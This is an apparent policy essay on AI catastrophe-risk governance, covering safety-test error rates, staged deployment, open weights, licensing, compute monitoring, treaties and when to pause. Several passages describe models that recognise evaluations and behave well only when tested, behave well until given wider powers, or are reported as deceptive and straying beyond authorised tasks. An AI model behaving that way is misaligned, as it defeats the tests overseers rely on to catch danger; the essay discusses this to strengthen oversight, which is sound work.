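All of these regimes depend on tests that make mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous, meaning they would cause a catastrophe if people used them. A test catches 70 percent of them and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 30 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. So 30 of the 840 models that pass, or 3.6 percent, are dangerous. A transition to a model that has passed contributes 0.036 to H instead of 0.105.

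The other 160 models fail, and 90 of them are safe. Most developers who protest that their failed model is harmless will therefore be right, and a regulator will find it hard to keep refusing them.

The result also depends on the share of models that are dangerous before testing, which nobody knows. If that share is 1 percent, then 0.3 percent of the models that pass the same test are dangerous, and if it is 50 percent, then 25 percent are.

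Repeating the test looks like an easy improvement. If a second test misses dangerous models independently of the first, it catches 70 percent of the 30 that got through, and only 9 remain. But two tests often have the same blind spot. Suppose that 15 of the 100 dangerous models recognise this kind of test and always behave well in it. The first test then caught 70 of the other 85, and the second catches about 12 of the 15 in that group that got through, but none of the 15 that recognise it. More rounds don't help with those, and each round wrongly fails another tenth of the safe models:

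| Tests a model has to pass | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Dangerous share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Two, with independent misses | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| Two, if 15 models always pass | 18 | 729 | 2.4% |
| Ten, if 15 models always pass | 15 | 314 | 4.6% |

Models can often tell that they are in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when models were shown transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Recognising a test doesn't make a model behave differently, but a model with a hidden aim would have to recognise tests to hide it. Evaluators therefore gain more from adding a different kind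 of evidence, such as by examining the model's internal workings or watching how it behaves in real work, than from running more tests of the same kind.

### Acting on the result

A regulator could make every new AI model wait for a fixed period, or it could hold back only those that fail safety tests. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a rule that responds to test results does better than a fixed delay.

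The numbers from the test above show why. Suppose that a year of extra work makes half of the dangerous models safe, and that the world faces a background risk from all causes of 0.2 percent a month, which a successful transition would end. If developers hold back only the models that fail the test, each for a year, and then use them without retesting, the average wait across all models is about two months and the total risk is 6.8 percent. If every model waits two months, the total risk is 9.3 percent. If every model waits a year, the total risk is 7.3 percent, which is still higher than when only the failing models wait, because most of the delay falls on models that were already safe.

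As long as testing costs nothing, the best rule that uses test results can't be worse than the best fixed delay, since a developer could ignore the results. But the advantage disappears if developers keep training failed models until they pass. If the 70 dangerous models that failed learned to pass the same test without becoming any safer, all 100 would go into use. A regulator can make this harder by keeping some of its tests secret.

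OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety test results, Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

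The decision is good evidence that a company facing heavy competition will sometimes cancel a planned release because of its own test results. It is weaker evidence about transition risk, because cancelling a release doesn't stop internal use. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could have waived it. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which could mean that OpenAI had repaired the fault or only that the later model was better at passing tests.

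### Deploying in stages

Staged deployment produces evidence that tests can't provide, because people use the model for real work while the developer can still change course. A full sequence might look like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on isolated computers | Dangerous abilities and attempts to escape | Yes, unless the model gets out |
| Use by a small internal team | Behaviour on long, real tasks | Yes |
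| Use across the company, including AI research | How much it speeds up research, and whether it hides faults in its work | Partly, because later models may inherit the faults |
| Access for trusted partners | Weaknesses that outside experts find, and software that needs repair | Yes |
| Public access on the developer's computers | Rare failures and unexpected kinds of misuse | Yes, but not for harm already done |
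| Published weights | What people do after removing the safeguards | No |

The size of a deployment stage limits which failures it can reveal. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 uses, but a 95 percent chance of appearing in 300,000. A rule that lets a developer move on after 30 days therefore does little to catch rare failures unless it also sets a minimum number of uses. Some problems will appear only in the later stages, such as those that arise when thousands of copies work together or when a whole financial market relies on the same model. A model that behaves well until it has wider powers would also pass the early stages.

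Staged deployment lowers transition risk only if evidence from one stage can stop the next from going ahead. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 was weak in this respect. Sam Altman announced it as "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Neither the company nor the government published a standard the model had to meet before everyone could use it.

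Members of Congress had already complained about this kind of secrecy. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, four House members asked for the legal basis, technical evaluations and criteria behind them (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five senators sent a letter that called the standards opaque and raised basic questions about the government's voluntary review of new models (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A company that doesn't know what the government is looking for can't fix its model in advance, so a secret standard causes delay without giving companies much reason to make models safer.

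### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is the one deployment stage that nobody can undo. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights on November 4. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have restricted or withdrawn the model. On December 3, the model led all other open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

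As a precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material protects open weights better than a filter does, because users can switch a filter off, though someone could still train the published model on the missing material. But the model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so most of the gain in hacking ability remained.

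A single decision to publish a model creates a lasting background risk, because the developer cannot withdraw other people's copies. Suppose misuse of a model carries a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe a month, and the developer would discover the danger after three months. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it then, and it adds a total of 0.0003 to H. If the model is published and people run copies for five years, it adds 0.006, or 20 times as much.

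If another company would have published an equally capable model six months later anyway, the first company's decision adds only six months of risk, or 0.0006. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but every company can use it, and if they all publish, the world gets the full five years of risk. Open weights also have benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and defenders can run it on their own computers.

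A licensing law should require separate approval to publish a model's weights, after a period of public access to the model, because emergency orders and European recalls come too late once other people have copies.

### Capture, relocation and delay

Critics of licensing worry that established companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. It adds that a regulator that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most expertise.

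Politico revealed in October that Anthropic had pitched a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Anthropic says the draft contains policies it has advocated since June, and the thresholds resemble those in California's law. Even so, a company would benefit from a rule that rarely allowed the government to stop it.

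Capture would do harm mainly by making tests easier to pass. If a captured evaluator caught 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 70 percent, 6.9 percent of the models that passed would be dangerous, almost twice the share at the higher catch rate. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this risk by having the government do the testing. Because the US has only about five frontier developers, this may also be faster than building a private industry of evaluators, though the government would still depend on the developers for access and some expertise.

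Another objection is that strict rules will drive AI development abroad. Suppose the test lowers the share of dangerous models from 10 to 3.6 percent where the law requires it, and a fifth of frontier models come from developers who move elsewhere and skip it. The average is then 4.9 percent, about half the original share. The rule could raise the overall share if developers abroad were much more careless. If 20 percent of their models were dangerous, moving about 39 percent of development abroad would cancel the benefit. Governments can discourage moves by applying their rules to every company that sells in their market, as the EU does. This works poorly against models that anyone can download, such as Moonshot's, and hardly at all against internal use in another country.

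Licensing also takes time, during which people remain exposed to other dangers. If a new model would end a background risk of 0.2 percent a month from all causes, a three-month review adds 0.006 to H. The test lowers H by 0.069, so it would be worth a delay of up to 34 months. A three-month delay is still worthwhile when ordinary deaths are counted. The test lowers the chance that everyone dies, from 10 to 3.6 percent, which saves more than 500 million lives on average. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so some 15 million would die during a three-month review of a model that could have saved them all.

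Those figures apply if one new model in ten is dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is, the same test is worth a delay of about ten days. Long reviews therefore make sense for models much more capable than any before them, but requiring the same review for every minor update could add more risk than it removes.

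## Compute monitoring and agreements that bind several developers

A licensing law binds only the developers under one government's jurisdiction. Restraining the others requires an agreement among companies or countries, and each party will want proof that the rest are complying. Compute is a natural thing to check, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make.

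Monitoring compute lowers no risk by itself. It helps to enforce a rule, so it lowers whichever risk the rule lowers. A limit on training means fewer or smaller advances in capability, which lowers transition risk. A limit on running models, such as a cap on how many copies of a dangerous model may work at once, lowers background risk. There is one important exception. A limit on how much a company uses its own models for AI research restricts running them, but it mainly lowers transition risk, because it slows work on the next model. (Background risk again means the risk from AI in use, unless the text mentions other causes.)

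### What monitors can see

Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of technical feasibility, defines as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors then have to check all compute above that quantity. The threshold can be a total number of operations, which suits a limit on training a model, or a number of operations per second, which suits a limit on the size of a data centre. Four methods of checking come up most often:

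| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns AI chips, and where the chips should be | What the chips are doing, and any chips sold before the register began |
| Reports by companies and data centres | How an owner divides compute between training, customers and safety | False entries, and chips that the owner leaves out |
| On-chip mechanisms | Whether a chip has passed a set limit | Older chips without the mechanism, and tampering |
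| Inspection | Which chips are present and what they are running | Sites that inspectors don't know about |

A register of new chips is fairly easy to keep because so few factories make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also calls for countries to track down chips already sold, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running continuously would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for any training run.

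On-chip mechanisms would enforce a limit as well as detect violations. A chip could stop after a set number of operations until its owner entered a new licence, or block high-speed data exchange with chips outside a small fixed group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a plan called the Compute Pause Button, but acknowledges that not all the hardware is ready.

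Companies could report how they use their compute without new chips, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how. A company logs every job its chips run, including who started it, which model it used and how long it took. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from those it says don't advance capabilities. An outside auditor then checks the result. In the paper's example, a company that is slowing down uses 20 percent of its compute to advance capabilities, compared with 66 percent for a company that isn't.

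Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. The effect of that error depends on how strict the rule is. Suppose the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute. Under a rule that capped capability research at 20 percent, the company could use 26 percent without being caught. If progress rises with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, capabilities would then grow 14 percent faster than the rule intends. Under a near-total ban that allowed only 0.06 percent, the same error would let capabilities grow about ten times as fast as intended. Auditing could therefore be accurate enough to support a slowdown well before it is accurate enough to support a halt.

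Even rules that don't mention compute may depend on such records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the example of a required delay before a company may use a new model internally. To verify the delay, auditors have to know that no chips are secretly running the model and that the company isn't doing its research through a version sold to customers. Anthropic has begun publishing how it allocates compute and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This is a useful trial, although companies that volunteer to disclose are the easiest to audit.

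The tools for verifying a treaty between rivals are further from ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification would let them run again for permitted work, such as serving customers with existing models.

### Training thresholds and efficient models

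Kaplan disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A rule with a 10²⁶ threshold, like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would have missed them. The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls it bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute.

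Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement applies to only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have needed more compute. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could produce an equally capable model with 10²⁶. If only models more capable than that are dangerous, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations still covers them for now.

It won't catch them for long. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of three times. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ today:

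| Years from now | At threefold gains a year | At sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today after about 2.6 years, instead of 4.2. Cheating would also become harder to spot. Training with 10²⁶ operations in three months takes roughly 13,000 H100s at full speed, which fill a large building and use a lot of electricity. After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 360 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time.

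One response is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could do so whenever a model using less compute matches an earlier one on broad tests. But each reduction means inspecting more chips and more owners, and monitoring could eventually have to extend to ordinary computers, which *How to Catch a GPU* does not analyze. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research into better algorithms instead.

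Another response is to limit the result of training instead of the compute used. The limits proposed by OpenAI's Pachocki depend partly on how well a model predicts text, so they would not become looser as training grew more efficient. However, inspectors would need access to the model to check them, and would discover a violation only after someone had trained the model.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little

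A company that slows down alone gives up some of its lead, while its rivals keep creating much of the danger. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies this with three labs in his illustrative 18-month scenario, whose inputs are not estimates. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. At full speed, each lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety.

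At that pace, slowing all the labs enough to add one month would lower H by 0.083. Under a rule made for the labs' joint benefit, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered H by only 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving profits later. A lab deciding for itself requires a reduction of 0.083, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and because delay makes it less likely to win the prize.

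| What binds the labs | Share of compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety, with no limit on speed | 75% | 53.6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would achieve at the same research share. The 25 percent safety share also falls well short, because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If a common rule also limited speed, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

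Gan uses the 53.6 percent figure as a guide to what the White House Accord could achieve, since the accord audits safety without limiting speed. If the audits led every lab to devote five times as much of its compute to safety, more than half of the original H would remain, but the cut of about 45 percent would make the accord well worth having. The accord doesn't require any particular level of safety compute, though, and the model doesn't show that the audits would lead to one.

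The labs in Gan's model may also race harder than real ones would, because they earn no revenue from serving customers. When safety takes 25 percent of their compute, they put all the rest into research. Gan also chose the strength of the commercial prize so that the labs would race at 50 percent. The model therefore shows what follows if companies are racing because of the prize, but not whether they are. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would still lower it to 3.8 percent.

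### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change speed at any time, and find that profit-seeking firms may restrain themselves without government intervention. In their model, safety advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint is the stable outcome, because neither firm wants to risk its future profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

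Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models. A firm that keeps its progress secret until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. A duty to disclose internal capabilities could therefore make voluntary restraint more stable, even if the law did not limit the speed of development. This result depends on firms believing that the danger is high, because an executive who thinks the risk is small will race regardless of what he knows about his rivals.

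All the danger in this model is background risk, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up with capabilities. If capabilities are six months of full-speed progress ahead of safety, and safety advances at half that speed, the danger lasts for the first 12 months of the pause.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI.

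Mergers might slow such a race, and the three economists list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances. But mergers would also leave fewer people in control of the strongest AI models, which would make a seizure of power easier. Gan describes a way to end the race without mergers. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and incompletely, and their findings would also help foreign rivals and anyone training an AI model in secret.

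### Three proposals for an international agreement

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but doesn't predict. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040, with a five-year pause before then. In the group's scenario without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030. MIRI's draft would halt progress much earlier, and possibly for decades. The Compute Pause Button is a design for enforcing a halt and doesn't include treaty text.

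| Proposal | What it bans | How others check | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Racing to superintelligence and, during the pause, any advance in frontier capability | Declarations of compute, chip counts, audits of data centres, published research | Rivals can destroy their compute |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unapproved training above 10²², and research that leads towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other means of disrupting the project |
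| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training above a threshold that experts keep revising | Chip registers, supply-chain audits, reviews of compute logs | Chips that refuse to run, seizure of illegal chips, fines |

All three mainly lower transition risk. Existing models stay in use, so a treaty would need further rules to reduce the danger they pose. Scher and colleagues accept that limiting training isn't enough once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can automate much of AI research. Their November 2025 draft tries to stop progress before models reach that point. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. If that counts as automating much of it, the draft now also needs limits on running models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

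The proposals differ most in how they treat research into algorithms. Plan A makes it public, so that every country can see what the others are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. MIRI's draft bans the part that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. The Compute Pause Button would allow research and lower its threshold as algorithms improve.

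Plan A's openness removes much of the reason to race, but it also gives better methods to anyone with hidden chips. Sharing those methods is safe only if every group of chips big enough to use them is inspected. Because of Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN doubts that this condition would hold, and another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that its pause would therefore be shorter. A ban on research avoids this problem, but it requires policing what scientists may study and might also slow safety research, which often uses the same methods.

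Punishment is hardest to design for a country that cheats openly. Fines and chip seizures work against a company inside a cooperating country, but not against a government that has decided to leave the agreement. Plan A deals with this through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side keeps its data centres open to attack by the other, much as nuclear powers deter each other by remaining vulnerable.

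### How growing compute strains an agreement

A country that pauses AI development alone can hold its lead only until a rival catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that catching up would take 12 months from the same six-month lead, because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap narrows.

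If the leader alone pauses for those 12 months, the global risk in his scenario falls from 80 to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent if both countries pause. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can safely last longer. A cap on the monthly hazard rate lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, but when a foreign follower is racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. This is because the cap slows the leader mostly at the end, when the follower can catch up and its models are highly capable but less safe.

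Even when both countries comply, their agreement becomes harder to keep. Compute goes on growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months:

| Months into the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Findings needed per month to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
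| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The last column is the average rate at which inspectors would have to uncover a secret programme. This rate roughly doubles over two years because the time inspectors have to find the programme halves. With Gan's chosen values, after 18.9 months the required monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

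Gan chose the value of winning and the cost of inspection without evidence for either, so these dates are weak evidence of how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable. The effect is also worse when the two countries have the same capability and compute. In that case, if a 12-month lead would be decisive, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement works.

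Deterrence also offers less protection than it seems to. The monitoring in the table has a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time, which is just enough to make cheating unattractive on average. But a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time.

Some terms would help an agreement last. If both countries verifiably do the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable to each, and in Gan's example the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Capping the production of new chips would also help, because the catch-up time shrinks only while compute grows. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas in their plan for controlling chip supply.

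An agreement's benefit also depends on what happens when it ends. After a two-year pause by both countries, Gan's global risk falls to 7 percent if the first country to finish safely can also end the danger from the other. If it can't, and each country's programme has to continue to its own outcome, the risk is 79 percent, hardly better than with no pause. In this scenario, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader and resumes racing as soon as the pause ends. An agreement that ends at the most dangerous moment may therefore achieve very little.

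### What happens if an agreement lapses

An agreement that collapses can leave the next transition more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Suppose two countries pause at the start of Gan's 18-month period, compute keeps doubling every six months, and the agreement fails after two years. Developers then have 16 times as much compute, and by Gan's formulas they restart at four times the original speed and finish in about 6.5 months instead of 18. That leaves much less time to learn from each model before building the next.

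Whether transition risk ends up higher depends on how much safety knowledge they gained during the pause. Applying Gan's formulas to one country's programme gives these results:

| Case | Transition risk's contribution to H after the restart |
|---|---|
| No pause | 0.69 |
| Two-year pause with no safety learning | 1.68 |
| Two-year pause with half the usual safety learning | 0.60 |
| Two-year pause with the usual safety learning | 0.21 |

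The pause has to produce about 43 percent of the usual safety learning just to make up for the faster restart. A treaty that shut down all AI research, including safety research, could easily fall short. The figures also leave out any extra danger from speed.

Better algorithms can accumulate unused as well. Lifland calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause sudden bursts of progress when training resumes, or that another country could steal the methods. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after two years each chip could do as much training as 36 could at the start. With 16 times as many chips, developers could train as if they had nearly 600 times their original compute. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a real pause, because testing them takes compute too, but a rule that only postponed large training runs would not restrict most of that research.

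Lifland therefore prefers to limit compute for capability research in general. Countries could also agree in advance on a slow restart and write it into their own laws, so that the limits would outlast the treaty. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because people would lose the use of existing AI. Leaving the chips and factories in place makes their treaty easier to accept but quicker to break.

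### The case against treaties

Opponents can point out that no such treaty is close. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and both the United States and China see AI as important to their power. Rivals have limited dangerous technologies before, through nuclear arms control and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but arms control is rare. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, say this is partly because inspections reveal secrets the other side could use in a war. AI data centres may hold both military work and valuable commercial secrets.

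Enforcement could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose a treaty halves a transition risk of 10 percent, which lowers H by 0.054. If the threat to attack data centres adds a 0.05 percent monthly risk of a catastrophic war, it raises H by 0.03 over five years, cancelling more than half of the treaty's benefit. If the added risk of war were twice as high, the treaty would do more harm than good. Sanctions are safer, but they are less likely to stop a government that believes it is about to win.

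The treaty's powers might also outlast the danger that justified them. MIRI's draft involves tracking researchers and placing most AI chips where governments can monitor them, and an authoritarian government could use both against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near and someone can control it, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before it brought any benefit.

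As with licensing, established companies might gain the most, because a limit on new training keeps competitors behind unless the agreement lets them catch up, as Plan A does. A long halt would also leave people exposed for longer to disease and to background risk unrelated to AI.

These objections apply most strongly to a treaty that halts progress for decades, relies on a fixed compute threshold and has no plan for its own end, and much less to building the means of verification now. Audited reports of how companies use compute would support a domestic speed limit as well as a treaty, and they involve no threat to anyone's data centres. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add restrictions only as support for them grows.

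## When to slow down and for how long

Verified limits on compute would let governments slow AI development, but that leaves open how much delay is worth having. Each extra month before a transition adds background risk, and it may also make the transition safer. Waiting makes sense for as long as the second effect is larger. (Background risk in this section comes from all causes, including AI in use, except where the text names a single source.)

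### Binder's rule

Damon Binder modeled the simplest version of this tradeoff in 2021, and both Bostrom and Gan cite his model. The model has a single transition, the deployment of a superintelligent system. Until then, humanity faces a background risk of extinction. A successful deployment ends that risk, and a failed one is a catastrophe.

Let b be the background hazard per year, and s the chance that a deployment succeeds, which rises as researchers learn more. If b is constant, humanity survives to year t with probability e^(−bt), so the chance of a good outcome from deploying in that year is

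V = e^(−bt) × s

Waiting a little longer changes both factors. The first shrinks at a rate of b a year, and the second grows by the yearly rise in s divided by s. V therefore keeps rising as long as

(yearly rise in s) / s > b

The best time to deploy is when the proportional gain in the chance of success from waiting another year equals the background risk over that year. If the chance of success is 80 percent and another year would raise it to 82 percent, the proportional gain is 2.5 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if the background risk for that year is lower than about 2.5 percent.

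Suppose the transition risk, p, falls by a fixed fraction r each year. The yearly rise in s is then r × p, and s is 1 − p, so the two sides are equal when

p = b / (b + r)

If transition risk falls by a tenth each year and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to deploy is when transition risk reaches about 1 percent. If background risk is 1 percent a year, the best time is when transition risk reaches about 9 percent. Starting from a transition risk of 10 percent, that means waiting about 22 years in the first case and about one year in the second. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree by decades about when to deploy it, because they disagree about the risk from other sources.

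McAleese guesses that each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point. Starting from a 50 percent risk, a one-year delay would raise the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent, a relative gain of 2 percent. That justifies the delay if natural events are the only background risk, but not if background risk is 0.2 percent a month, or 2.4 percent a year.

The rule includes only the background risk that deployment would end. If superintelligence would prevent pandemics but not wars, the risk of war is no reason to hurry. The rule is also based only on the next moment of delay. If researchers need three years to complete a method that is useless until it is finished, the first year brings no gain, so the rule favours deploying at once, even though waiting all three years might be much better. Such cases require comparing whole delays, such as three years against none.

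Governments and companies may also apply the rule to their own survival instead of humanity's. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly risk of its own destruction would deploy at a transition risk of 9 percent, even if the risk to humanity is only 0.1 percent a year. Binder warns that spreading a new safety technique could then do harm by making a system just safe enough for such a government to use. The harm would occur only if, without the technique, the government would have waited until the risk was much lower, or others would have stopped it from deploying until then.

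### What a two-year delay has to achieve

The earlier worked example had a background risk of 0.2 percent a month and two transitions, with risks of 5 and 10 percent. Delaying both transitions by 24 months adds 0.048 to H. The transitions contribute 0.157, so the delay has to cut their contribution by 31 percent to break even. That means lowering the two risks to about 3.5 and 7 percent, or by about 17 percent a year.

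The required cut is proportional to the background risk:

| Background risk per month | Hazard added by 24 months | Cut in transition hazard needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.012 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.024 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 0.048 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.120 | 77% |

Above about 0.65 percent a month, even eliminating the transition risk wouldn't make up for the delay.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

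Bostrom asks the same question on behalf of people now alive. The patient in his surgery analogy can wait for a safer operation, but might die first. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5 percent risk of death each year. He also assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so people would live about 1,400 years on average.

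If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom's formula for that is nearly the same as Binder's, with the death rate in place of the risk of extinction. The table applies it to a system that would carry a 50 percent risk if launched today:

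| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long waits make sense only at intermediate rates of progress. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait for almost no benefit, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. When progress is 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 19 percent under Bostrom's formula but 1 percent under Binder's with a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. Nearly all of that difference arises because Bostrom's formula includes ordinary deaths.

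Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until a system exists, but then they can test the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

In several of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 5 percent a year before the system exists, 70 percent a year at first once it exists, and then 25 percent a year. If the 70 percent phase lasts three months and the 25 percent phase lasts a year, those 15 months lower a risk of 20 percent to about 11 percent. The same 15 months before the system exists would lower it only to about 19 percent.

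This is why Bostrom favours moving quickly to the point where a system is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios it is worth speeding up the first stage to reach the windfall sooner. The pause usually lasts months or a few years. It should be shorter if nearly finished systems make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, and longer if medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence.

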